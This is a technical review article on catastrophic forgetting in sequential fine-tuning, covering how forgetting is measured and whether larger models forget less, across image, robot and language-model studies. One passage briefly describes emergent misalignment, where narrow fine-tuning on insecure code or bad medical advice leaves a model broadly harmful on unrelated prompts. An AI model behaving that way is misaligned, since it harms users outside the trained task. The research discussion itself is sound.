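# Model size and catastrophic forgetting in sequential fine-tuning

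## What forgetting is and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting, or simply forgetting, is a neural network's loss of performance on earlier tasks or data as a result of later training. It is a practical problem because companies and researchers almost always adapt an existing language model to a new use instead of building one from scratch. They train it further on, for example, court rulings, a programming language, or examples of refusing dangerous requests. The model tends to improve at the new task and get somewhat worse at others. Large models may forget less than small ones, but findings differ, partly because studies measure forgetting in different ways.

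### Training a model, then training it again

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Today's language models have billions of them, and training sets their values. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes the loss, a single number that measures the mismatch. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the shifts.

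Pretraining is the long first run of this procedure over a broad collection of text. Fine-tuning continues it from the pretrained parameters on a much smaller, more specialized set. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on 5 billion to 100 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on 300,000 to 30 million. The boundary between the two phases is a convention. The glossary in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) calls it "simply a choice" to count the first two stages of a three-stage pipeline as pretraining.

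Sequential fine-tuning means training a pretrained model on one task or dataset after another, without the earlier data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, ran a miniature version of this with a 2-million-parameter language model. They trained it on addition, then reversing digits, then sorting them, then addition modulo 1000. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one.

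Full fine-tuning lets every parameter change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), trains far fewer. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 12,288 rows and as many columns, it holds about 151 million numbers; with two columns in B and two rows in A, LoRA trains only 49,152. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when fine-tuning begins. Its behavior on old inputs can still change during training, because BA contributes to the output on those inputs as well as new ones. When Marek and colleagues moved a 205-million-parameter model from general web text to mathematics, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

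Nothing in gradient descent protects what the model could do before. One step of training on new data replaces the parameters θ with

θ − η ∇L_new(θ)

where η is the learning rate and ∇L_new is the direction in which the loss on the new data rises fastest. The old data appear nowhere in this expression. To a first approximation, the step changes the loss on the old data by −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new. Old performance therefore improves if the two gradients point in similar directions, worsens if they oppose each other, and holds if they are perpendicular. But a model that has already fitted the old data well sits near a low point of the old loss, where ∇L_old is close to zero, and from there most moves of any size lead uphill.

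*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that a network that forgets one task while learning another can learn both if training interleaves them, so a network can forget a task it had the capacity to keep. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) attributes forgetting to the shared weights that also let networks generalize.

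Researchers knew in the 1980s that new learning would disturb old learning, but some expected the many small disturbances to cancel out. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one, then on the 17 that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the second training, as French recounts, its score on the first set had dropped from 100% to 20%. By round 15 it got none of them right. Because people forget far more gradually, McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic.

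### Three things a model can lose

A model may lose a task it was fine-tuned on earlier, as when the miniature model stopped adding after it learned other operations. It may also lose knowledge from pretraining, such as facts, languages and arithmetic that it was never separately trained on. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports both kinds of loss after sequential fine-tuning on instructions, and the amount varied with the type of task, the stage of training and the model.

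A model may also lose a disposition, which is a tendency to behave a certain way, such as truthfully or harmfully, without being prompted to. A capability is something the model is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls dispositions "propensities" and illustrates them with a choice among $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance, and $500 with a 1% chance. The middle option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5). A model that can do the multiplication may still choose badly because it is too cautious or too reckless.

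"Forgetting" is a slightly awkward word for a change in a model's disposition. More capability helps on a test, or at least does not hurt, but a disposition can be too strong as well as too weak, so there may be no score that simply falls when it changes. It is more useful to measure how far the disposition has shifted and on which inputs.

Most studies measure performance on earlier tasks or knowledge from pretraining. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tabulated 13 earlier studies of forgetting in language models. Nine tested factual knowledge, two tested whether the model was still willing to answer, and none tested the style or scope of its answers. *CapTrack*'s own tests separately measure what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it will do by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions.

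The separation is useful in one of their cases. After they trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its scores rose by 0.4% on a hard knowledge test and 0.7% on following instructions, but fell by 16.4% on multilingual tests. Its measure of verbosity also shifted by 4.3%. The knowledge test alone would not have revealed any forgetting. The usual forgetting scores give only indirect evidence about whether a narrow trained behavior spreads through a model, because that question concerns the model's dispositions.

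### Counting right answers

The simplest yardsticks compare accuracy on an old task before the new training, a₀, with accuracy after it, a₁:

absolute drop = a₀ − a₁

relative drop = (a₀ − a₁) / a₀

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, prefer the relative drop, arguing that the absolute drop depends on the model's initial performance and has misled earlier comparisons between models of different skill. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, also use a relative drop, but average it over every stage of a five-task sequence. With this average, two models with the same final score can get different forgetting scores if one collapsed early and the other late.

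Multiple-choice tests bring in guessing. Suppose a model knows a fraction t of the answers and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = t + (1 − t)/k, and solving for t gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

t = (ka − 1) / (k − 1)

An accuracy of 25% on a four-choice test becomes zero after correcting for guessing. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, use the corrected accuracy as an upper limit on how much a model could forget.

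To see how much the choice matters, suppose we give a small model and a large one the same four-choice test before and after fine-tuning them on a different task.

| | Small model | Large model | Forgot more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before and after | 40%, 32% | 80%, 64% | |
| Absolute drop | 8 points | 16 points | Large |
| Relative drop | 20% | 20% | Tie |
| Chance-corrected accuracy, before and after | 20%, 9.3% | 73.3%, 52% | |
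| Share of chance-corrected accuracy lost | 53% | 29% | Small |

The large model's absolute drop in accuracy was twice the small model's, but their relative drops were equal. After correction for guessing, the small model lost over half of its starting score, while the large one lost less than a third. The ranking reverses only when the scores are corrected for guessing and the drop is divided by the starting score. Correction alone multiplies every drop on a four-choice test by 4/3, which gives 10.7 points for the small model and 21.3 for the large one, so the large model still has the bigger drop.

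If fine-tuning is so destructive that both models end up guessing, each has lost everything the test could detect. Yet the small model's accuracy has fallen by only 15 points (a relative drop of 37.5%), while the large model's has fallen by 55 points (about 69%). This is the floor effect, in which a weak model appears to forget little because it started near chance and had little accuracy to lose. In one model family that Luo and colleagues tested for domain knowledge, the smallest model started at 27.2% on a four-choice benchmark, barely above guessing, and the largest at 33.1%. Correcting for chance only partly fixes the problem for such low scores, because dividing by a corrected score of two or three points turns ordinary noise into very large percentages.

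Average accuracy can also hide forgetting, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others gets the same score. Harmon and colleagues therefore track each question separately. They count flips from right to wrong as forgetting and flips from wrong to right as backward transfer, the benefit of new training for old tasks. From each count they subtract the flips expected from lucky guesses, (1 − a₀)(1 − a₁)/(k − 1). For a model that falls from 80% (a₀) to 70% (a₁) on a four-choice test (k = 4), this is 2 points. If 10% of the answers flipped from right to wrong, 8 points of forgetting remain (the paper's text gives about 6, but its formula gives 8).

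### Loss, outputs and the forgetting frontier

Accuracy registers only whether an answer is right. The loss also registers how confident the model was, and it needs no test questions. Bethune and colleagues measure forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss:

rise = L_pt(after) − L_pt(before)

where L_pt is the average of −log p over held-out pretraining text and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A loss of 3.2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 4.1% for the correct token, and a rise of 0.1 nats lowers that to about 3.7%. Since 0.1 nats is hard to picture as a loss of ability, Marek and colleagues sometimes convert it into wasted pretraining: a score of 90% on their scale means that the fine-tuned model predicts the old text only as well as if it had seen 10% fewer tokens in the first place.

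Another approach ignores correct answers and compares the model with its former self. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, scores the fine-tuned model against the base model's own predictions, so that the base model's initial skill drops out of the measurement. A close relative is the KL divergence, which for a single next token is

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

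with p(y) the original model's probability for token y, q(y) the fine-tuned model's, and the sum running over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree completely. A model that corrects an old mistake also scores above zero, so the KL divergence measures change, and the change need not be damage.

All of these numbers depend on how hard the new training pushed. A model that learned nothing new forgets nothing, and one that took large steps for a long time may score well on the new task at the old one's expense. Comparing one run of a small model with one run of a large model can therefore mislead. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, get round this by fine-tuning each model at many learning rates, testing it on both tasks at many points along the way, and plotting every result. The outer edge of the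 cloud is the forgetting frontier, the best old-task performance the model can keep at each level of new-task performance:

frontier(b) = the highest a_old among all runs and checkpoints with a_new ≥ b

If one model's frontier lies above another's throughout, that model forgets less at every level of new learning. Marek and colleagues often compare models at a single point on each frontier by training them all to the same loss on the new data and then measuring how much each has forgotten. The frontier does not correct for the floor effect, however, because its axes are still ordinary accuracies.

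These measures also do not distinguish between knowledge the model has lost and knowledge it has stopped showing. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites cases in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restores a lost ability. French describes an older check of this kind, the savings measure, which records how quickly a network relearns what it seemed to have forgotten.

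### What "larger" means

In language-model studies, a larger model is usually one with more parameters. The extra parameters can come from more layers (depth) or more units in each layer (width). Graldi and colleagues look mainly at width. "Scale" can also mean more pretraining data. Ramasesh and colleagues compare image models of different sizes and, to test the effect of data separately, pretrain one model on varying fractions of the same image collection.

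In practice these meanings are hard to separate. Bethune and colleagues aimed for 100 tokens of pretraining text per parameter, so their 1.27-billion-parameter model was trained on about 20 times as much text as their 41-million-parameter one. If every model instead gets the same text, the small models get far more tokens per parameter, a rough measure of how full a model is. In an extreme case, Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter. If a small model trained this way forgets badly, the cause could be its size or how full it is.

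These distinctions matter most for narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one restricted kind of example, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Sometimes the trained behavior appears only on inputs like the training data, which is called containment. In other cases, fine-tuning also changes behavior on unrelated inputs, which is called spread. In one form of spread, emergent misalignment, the model becomes broadly harmful on prompts unrelated to its training. Keeping old abilities through fine-tuning does not by itself show that the new behavior is contained, so even if larger models forget less, whether they contain narrow trained behaviors is a separate question.

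## The finding that larger pretrained models forget less

The claim that larger models forget less comes mainly from Ramasesh and colleagues at Google, who worked mostly with image classifiers. They got the idea from large language models, which did well on tasks even though examples of those tasks made up a tiny share of the pretraining text and had probably appeared many training steps earlier. The models therefore seemed to retain what they had learned.

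### Two halves of CIFAR-10

The experiments used ResNets, which pass small filters across an image, and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information from different patches. The five ResNets had 14 million to 62.6 million parameters, and the three transformers had 5.7 million, 19.6 million and 86.7 million. All eight first learned to classify images from ImageNet21k, which contains about 14 million in some 26,000 categories.

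The researchers then fine-tuned each model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, which they split into two tasks. The first task covered airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the second covered dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each task had its own output layer, so training on the second could hurt performance on the first only by changing the layers the tasks shared. The researchers compared the models by their forgetting frontiers.

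The smallest transformer lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first task, while the largest lost less than 0.5%. The ResNets' frontiers also improved with size. In earlier work on the same kind of split, a small ResNet lost close to 40% without replay (mixing old examples into the new training) and 5% with it. The largest transformer therefore lost less without replay than that ResNet did with it.

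The floor effect cannot explain this result, because both the smallest and largest transformers started far above chance. After fine-tuning on the first task, the smallest scored 95.3% and the largest 99.4%, while guessing among five classes would score 20%. Dividing each model's drop in accuracy by its starting score barely changes the comparison.

Ramasesh and colleagues also fitted a power law,

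E(N) ≈ c · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and E is the best average error on the two tasks. On CIFAR-10 the exponent α was close to 1, which means that doubling the size roughly halves the error. But E counts every mistake, including those a model would make if it forgot nothing. On the first task alone, before any training on the second, the error already falls from 4.7% for the smallest transformer to 0.6% for the largest. That is a 7.5-fold improvement for a 15-fold increase in size, equivalent to an exponent of about 0.74. Much of the power law may therefore describe better classifiers, and the accuracy drops and frontiers are better evidence about forgetting.

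The pattern held on six other datasets: pet breeds, flowers, birds, cars, clip art and photographed house numbers. The exponents varied a lot, from 0.31 on house numbers to 0.99 on flowers for transformers. A 15-fold increase in size would therefore cut the error by a little over half on house numbers and by 93% on flowers. Results for the smaller ResNets were also less tidy than on CIFAR-10.

House numbers are a useful test because ImageNet21k has no classes for digits. When the researchers froze a pretrained ResNet and trained only a new output layer, it reached 38% accuracy on house numbers, compared with 90% when they trained the whole network. On pet breeds, it reached 90% with only the output layer trained and 92% with the whole network trained. Learning house numbers therefore required large changes inside the network, and the larger models still forgot less.

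Larger pretrained models also forgot less on longer task sequences. On ten tasks of ten classes each, the largest transformer lost an average of 1.8% accuracy per task and at most 2.9%. Another test used a single output layer for all tasks and changed the images under each label, so that "aquatic mammals" meant dolphins in the first task and whales in the second. Larger models still forgot less, so their advantage did not depend on having separate output layers.

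### Size helped only after pretraining

A larger model might forget less simply because it learned the first task better. To check this, Ramasesh and colleagues trained ResNets of each size from scratch on the same two tasks. They stopped fine-tuning the pretrained ResNets on the first task early, so that each one's best accuracy matched that of the same-sized ResNet trained from scratch.

In these experiments, the networks trained from scratch forgot much more than the pretrained ones and did not clearly benefit from being larger. Larger pretrained networks forgot less even with this handicap, so better first-task accuracy cannot explain the advantage of pretraining.

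The control has some gaps. The pretrained and from-scratch networks were matched on accuracy, but the from-scratch networks trained for 15,000 steps on each task and the pretrained ones for a few hundred at most. The control included no transformers, because the 19.6-million-parameter transformer could not exceed 75% on the first task without pretraining, compared with over 98% with it. The larger ResNets had more layers rather than wider ones, and Mirzadeh and colleagues found in 2021 that widening a network does reduce forgetting.

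More pretraining also helped. The middle-sized transformer's frontier improved steadily between 50,000 and 250,000 pretraining steps, and no model got worse with longer pretraining, although later work has found that very long pretraining can harm language models. When pretrained on only a sixteenth of the ImageNet21k images, the same transformer lost about 3% on the first CIFAR-10 task. Using more of the images reduced forgetting further, though in the ten-task sequence the gains leveled off near the full dataset. ResNets pretrained without labels showed a similar benefit from size.

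By contrast, the length of training on the first task hardly mattered. Accuracy leveled off after about 500 steps, and training for ten times as many did not change the frontier. Internal activations for different classes were also further apart in larger pretrained models, which may partly explain why they forget less.

### Losses on the pretraining task

These results all concern tasks that the models learned by fine-tuning. An appendix to the paper covers their original task, sorting images into the ImageNet21k categories. The table gives each model's accuracy on that task before and after fine-tuning, and the fraction retained (accuracy after divided by accuracy before).

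| Model | Parameters | Before | After CIFAR-10 | Retained | After house numbers | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, small | 5.7M | 27.2% | 18.6% | 68% | 0.9% | 3% |
| Transformer, medium | 19.6M | 37.0% | 32.2% | 87% | 7.8% | 21% |
| Transformer, large | 86.7M | 47.7% | 43.0% | 90% | 30.2% | 63% |
| ResNet26 | 14.0M | 37.9% | 12.3% | 33% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5M | 40.8% | 14.3% | 35% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
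| ResNet101 | 42.5M | 43.2% | 16.8% | 39% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| ResNet152 | 58.1M | 44.5% | 19.4% | 44% | 0.21% | 0.5% |
| ResNet200 | 62.6M | 44.6% | 20.8% | 47% | 0.27% | 0.6% |

Within each family, larger models retained a larger fraction of their original accuracy. But the losses were often severe, and even the largest transformer lost over a third of its accuracy after learning house numbers. Accuracy is easier to lose when sorting images into 26,000 categories than into five, because small internal changes are probably enough to make a model confuse similar categories. Even so, a model that barely forgets one fine-tuned task while learning the next can lose a good deal of what it learned in pretraining.

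The floor effect appears in this table. After training on house numbers, ResNet200 had lost more points than ResNet26 (44.3 against 37.9), although both had lost almost all their accuracy. In some comparisons, the type of network mattered more than size. After training on CIFAR-10, the smallest transformer retained 68% of its accuracy, while ResNet200, with eleven times as many parameters, retained 47%. However, the table has only one score per model for each new task, so unlike the frontiers, it does not compare models when they have learned the new task equally well.

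### Pretraining and flat minima

Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, found the same advantage for pretraining in text models. They compared two copies of DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, one pretrained and the other started from random values. Both learned five topic-sorting tasks in a row. Each task had about 279,000 examples, which was enough for the random copy to nearly match the pretrained one. Just after learning each task, the random copy averaged 94.2% accuracy on it and the pretrained copy 95.2%. By the end of the sequence, accuracy on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 26.4 points for the random copy and 9.5 for the pretrained copy.

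On five more varied text datasets, the randomly initialized model lost 36.7 points and the pretrained model lost 16.7. With replay, the randomly initialized model lost 21.6 points, still more than the pretrained model lost without it.

Their explanation starts from the shape of the loss around a trained model. The old loss has almost no gradient there, so the damage from a later change Δw in the parameters depends mainly on curvature:

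rise in old loss ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δw‖²

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old task's loss, and λ_max, its largest eigenvalue, is the curvature in the steepest direction. If two models' weights move equally far, the old task's loss can rise much less for the model in a wide, flat basin than for the one in a narrow basin. Mehta and colleagues found that pretrained and randomly initialized models moved comparable distances, and that the old task's loss rose less in the pretrained ones.

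They also measured sharpness, which is how much the loss can rise within a small neighborhood of the trained parameters. Pretraining lowered sharpness in every case, but larger drops in sharpness did not come with larger drops in forgetting. On five image datasets, sharpness fell about twentyfold, from 2.1 to 0.1, but forgetting fell by only a quarter. On the five text datasets, sharpness fell by just 13% to 40%, depending on the size of the neighborhood, but forgetting fell by more than half.

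A training method that seeks flat regions gave the theory mixed support. It cut the pretrained image model's forgetting from 38.3 to 25.6 points, as the theory predicts, but the measured sharpness did not fall. Flatness may well matter, but the sharpness score is a poor guide to how much, because it samples only 100 random directions among millions.

Their comparison of model sizes is less often noticed. It used three text models with the same pretraining text, fine-tuned in sequence without replay.

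| | DistilBERT (66M) | BERT-base (110M) | BERT-Large (336M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost, five tasks | 16.7 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| Points lost, fifteen tasks | 18.8 | 19.2 | 23.4 |
| Accuracy when first learned, fifteen tasks | 64.4% | 70.8% | 75.7% |

On the five-task sequence, the larger models forgot less. On the fifteen-task sequence, they lost more points, and the losses were about equal relative to what the models had first learned, at 29%, 27% and 31%. The paper says that larger models forget less on both sequences, but these numbers support that only for the shorter one. In the paper's comparison of pretraining text, RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained on more varied text, lost 9.5 points on the five tasks. This was slightly less than BERT-Large lost, though BERT-Large has well over twice as many parameters.

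### Robot models

More recent support comes from vision-language-action models, which control a robot's movements based on camera images and a written instruction. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares two pretrained models of about 3 billion parameters, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, with three policies of 15 million to 26 million parameters trained largely from scratch. Each model learned sequences of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove, by imitating recorded demonstrations.

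With replay of about 20% of the old data, Pi0's success rate on earlier tasks rose by an average of 1.6 points and GR00T's fell by 2.7, while the small policies lost 12.7 to 24.5 points. With 2% replay, the two large models lost 12 and 18 points and the small policies lost 46 to 52 on three of the four sets of tasks.

This resistance to forgetting depended on replay. Without it, Pi0 lost 70 points and GR00T lost 75 on tasks that involved putting groceries in a basket. Yet in *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained robot model on three similar task sequences without replay, and its average change on earlier tasks ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.4. They used LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts instead of from demonstrations. Forgetting increased when they removed LoRA, on-policy learning or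 the large pretrained model, so the training method can matter as much as pretraining.

The large and small robot models differed in size, pretraining and design. To separate these factors, the imitation study also trained the Pi0 design from scratch. With 20% replay, this version forgot no more than the pretrained one, but its average success rate was 66%, compared with 86% for the pretrained one. Some of its apparent stability may come from having learned less. When the researchers kept only 0.2% of the old data, all versions forgot a lot, and the one pretrained on robot data forgot least.

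A small comparison of five versions of Pi0 trained from scratch suggests that size can help even without pretraining. The smallest, with about 17 million parameters, lost 11 points on earlier tasks, while the largest, with about 650 million, gained 5. This differs from the result for from-scratch ResNets. But the comparison omits success rates, so some versions may have had little to forget, and the smallest also used a different kind of vision network.

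Models that scored low on old tasks sometimes still retained some of the skill. The researchers took the vision and language layers of a Pi0 model that had since been trained on a new task and retrained it on the previous one. The model regained its earlier peak in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small policy needed 33% to 187%.

### Early evidence from language models

Although language models had inspired the work, Ramasesh and colleagues ran only a preliminary test on them. They fine-tuned models of 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on IMDb film reviews for 1,500 steps, then on English Wikipedia for 10,000. The best joint next-token accuracy on the two datasets improved with model size. This is weaker evidence than the image results, because larger language models predict almost any text better, so a large model could forget as much as a small one and still have a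 higher joint score.

Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, started from T0, a language model that had already learned to follow instructions on 50 datasets. They taught it eight new tasks in sequence, including writing haiku and simplifying text, while replaying 1% of the data from earlier tasks. On average, the 3-billion-parameter version's final score on each task was 98.0% of the score of a model fine-tuned on that task alone, and the 11-billion-parameter version's was 99.8%. When they taught single tasks without replay, the 3-billion-parameter model forgot catastrophically, but replaying 0.25% of the earlier data almost entirely prevented this.

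They attributed the low forgetting to pretraining rather than size, because T5-small, a much smaller pretrained model, also kept most of what it learned. On questions about COVID-19, for instance, it retained 91% of its benchmark score, against 95% for a 3-billion-parameter model of the same family. This is good evidence that a small model can retain what it learns when it has replay, but replay left so little forgetting that a larger model could not have improved much on it. Their evidence for pretraining is also less direct than it looks, because the randomly initialized 3-billion-parameter model had learned hardly anything it could forget. Even when it trained only on haiku, it scored 9.6 on that task, against 63.0 for the pretrained model.

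*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) measures the effect of size more directly. Two models, with 405 million and about 10 billion parameters, were each trained on 300 billion tokens from one English collection and then 300 billion from another, without replay. Loss on the first collection rose by 0.27 nats in the small model and 0.23 in the large one. The paper presents this as a sign that larger models forget less, but the gap is small for a 24-fold difference in size. Relative to its starting loss, the large model's loss rose slightly more (13% against 12%). The small model was also trained on about 740 tokens per parameter in the first stage, compared with about 31 for the large one, so this difference could explain the gap as well as size could.

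Later fine-tuning studies on language models have often not found that larger models forget less. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports the same trade-off between new learning and forgetting at 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting across most capabilities, and *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports more forgetting in bigger models.

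## Language-model studies in which size does not help

Luo and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) found that larger language models forgot more than smaller ones. They used BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual, instruction-tuned models, at 1.1, 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on five writing tasks in the same order: simplifying text, replying to someone who describes an emotional experience, writing the question that a passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines that meet a condition, such as containing a given word.

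Before the sequence and after every task, the researchers tested each model on MMLU (a four-choice test of knowledge in many subjects), six reasoning tests, and RACE (reading exams for middle and high school). On MMLU, the average relative drop over the five stages was 9.5% for the smallest model, 10.7% and 14.6% for the middle two, and 18.4% for the largest.

### Scores that ended near chance

The raw MMLU scores make this trend much less convincing. The smallest model fell from 27.19% to 23.84% and the largest from 33.08% to 25.61%. Guessing would score 25%, so both ended up with almost no knowledge the test could detect.

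This looks like the floor effect. If every model fell exactly to chance, the smallest would lose 8% of its starting score and the largest 24%. Luo and colleagues point out that all the models ended close to random guessing, and suggest that the larger models' better starting scores may explain the trend.

The reasoning and reading scores are more informative because they stayed above chance. Guessing would average 25% on RACE, whose questions also have four options, and about 37% across the six reasoning tests, whose questions have two to five. The table shows the share of its above-chance score that each model lost. It includes two sizes of mT0, which was trained on similar instruction data but has a different design, with separate parts for reading the input and writing the output.

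| Model | Reasoning, before and after | Share above chance lost | Reading, before and after | Share above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 47.4%, 42.0% | 50% | 36.8%, 27.3% | 81% |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 48.3%, 45.0% | 29% | 42.7%, 30.1% | 71% |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 56.2%, 47.0% | 47% | 48.3%, 31.4% | 73% |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 59.2%, 49.2% | 44% | 48.8%, 33.1% | 66% |
| mT0 1.2B | 45.4%, 40.2% | 59% | 35.1%, 29.5% | 55% |
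| mT0 3.7B | 48.6%, 38.4% | 86% | 41.1%, 30.5% | 66% |

For BLOOMZ, the correction removes the trend. The share of reasoning lost does not rise steadily with size, and the largest model lost the smallest share on the reading tests. The largest model did lose more points on reasoning than the smallest, 9.9 against 5.4, but it had about twice as many to lose. By contrast, the larger of the two mT0 models lost a bigger share than the smaller one on both kinds of test. The floor effect does not explain that result, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

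Luo and colleagues also used one learning rate for every size. They trained the models of about 1 billion parameters on four GPUs instead of eight, with the same number of examples per GPU, so those models probably used smaller batches and took about twice as many steps. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that runs with similar gains on a new task can forget a lot or almost nothing, depending on the learning rate and batch size. At least the two larger BLOOMZ models are fairly comparable, because they learned the new tasks about equally well. On question writing, for example, both scored 59.7.

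A model's earlier training can matter more than its size. LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B have the same number of parameters, but Alpaca had also trained on 52,000 general instructions. LLaMA's average relative drop on reasoning was 31.3%, compared with 7.6% for Alpaca. The smallest and largest BLOOMZ models differed much less, with drops of 6.7% and 13.6%. Instruction training did not always help, however. BLOOMZ is an instruction-trained version of BLOOM, and at 7.1 billion parameters its drop was twice BLOOM's.

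The study also measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a similar one without the stereotype, which is closer to a disposition than its other measures. This preference weakened by 3% to 8% in all four BLOOMZ models, with no trend by size.

*RL's Razor* cites this study twice, alongside Ramasesh and colleagues, to support the claim that larger models forget less, so readers who know the study only through citations may misunderstand it.

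### Two experiments on the same Qwen models

The size test in *RL's Razor* avoids some of these problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions, using answers written by GPT-4o. They measured forgetting with six general tests of common sense, truthfulness, broad knowledge, following instructions, resolving ambiguous pronouns and writing code.

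One study fine-tuned models of three sizes to answer chemistry questions. For each size, it varied the learning rate, batch size, schedule and training length to trace a forgetting frontier, the trade-off between performance on the chemistry questions and on general tests. The larger models started with better general scores, but the trade-off looked the same at all three sizes, and every model that answered the chemistry questions well lost substantially on the general tests. The result comes from plotted curves for one new task, without a numerical estimate of the difference between sizes, so it could miss a modest effect.

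Comparing the heights of two frontiers can give a different answer from comparing their shapes. Suppose a large model starts 10 points above a small one on the old tests, and both lose 15 points while learning the new task. The large model's frontier is higher throughout, so judged by height it forgets less, even though both models lost the same number of points. *RL's Razor* compares the shapes and so concludes that size made no difference.

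*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested the same three sizes and a 1.5-billion-parameter version, and found that the larger models forgot more. The five new tasks closely followed those of Luo and colleagues, with a different set of headlines and 1,000 training examples per task. The six general tests were the same as in *RL's Razor*. The researchers used LoRA, so the number of parameters they trained was less than 0.5% of each model's total. They chose the learning rate and other settings in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and used them for every size.

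| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average general score before training | 48.1 | 58.4 | 66.2 | 68.3 |
| Points lost | 9.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 |
| Relative drop | 19.2% | 24.7% | 25.9% | 30.6% |
| Share lost after a rough correction for guessing | 34% | 38% | 38% | 44% |
| Points lost with a weak KL penalty | 5.1 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| Points lost with a stronger KL penalty | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
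| Points lost with replay | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.5 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 47.4, slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning. The relative drop rose with model size. The floor effect cannot account for this, because the drop still rises with size, though less steeply, after subtracting about 21 points, the average score expected from guessing across the six tests. This is the best evidence so far that a larger language model can forget more.

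Even so, this is evidence about only one training recipe. The KL penalty in the table discourages changes in the model's outputs by adding to the training loss a multiple of the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models. With a weak penalty, models of every size learned the new tasks at least as well as without it and forgot roughly half as much. The runs without the penalty were therefore well inside the forgetting frontier, and their ranking may not match that of the best possible runs at each size.

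The larger models still forgot more with the weak penalty and with replay of ordinary web text. With a penalty ten times stronger, forgetting nearly disappeared and no longer rose steadily with size, but the models also learned less. In the ordinary runs, the 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly more on the new tasks than the smallest model did (2.9 points against 2.3), so some of its extra forgetting may have come from learning more.

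### CapTrack's wider set of abilities

Thede and colleagues tested larger models and many more kinds of forgetting. They built CapTrack from 28 existing benchmarks. It covers a model's abilities, its default behavior and how it carries out a task, which includes keeping to a format, calling software tools, remembering commitments over a conversation and citing the right source. Each score measures the change relative to the same model before training.

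They applied it to seven models: Qwen 3 at 4, 14 and 80 billion parameters, Gemma 3 at 4 and 12 billion, and Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion. Each model trained on legal or medical material in two ways. Instruction training used 60,000 examples with model answers, half of them from the specialist field. Preference training used 126,000 pairs of answers and taught the model to favor the better answer in each pair.

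For most abilities, forgetting had no consistent relationship with size. The clearest exception was citation, where smaller models' scores fell more. After instruction training, citation scores fell by 4.6% to 8.2%, depending on the model family, mainly because models cited the wrong source more often.

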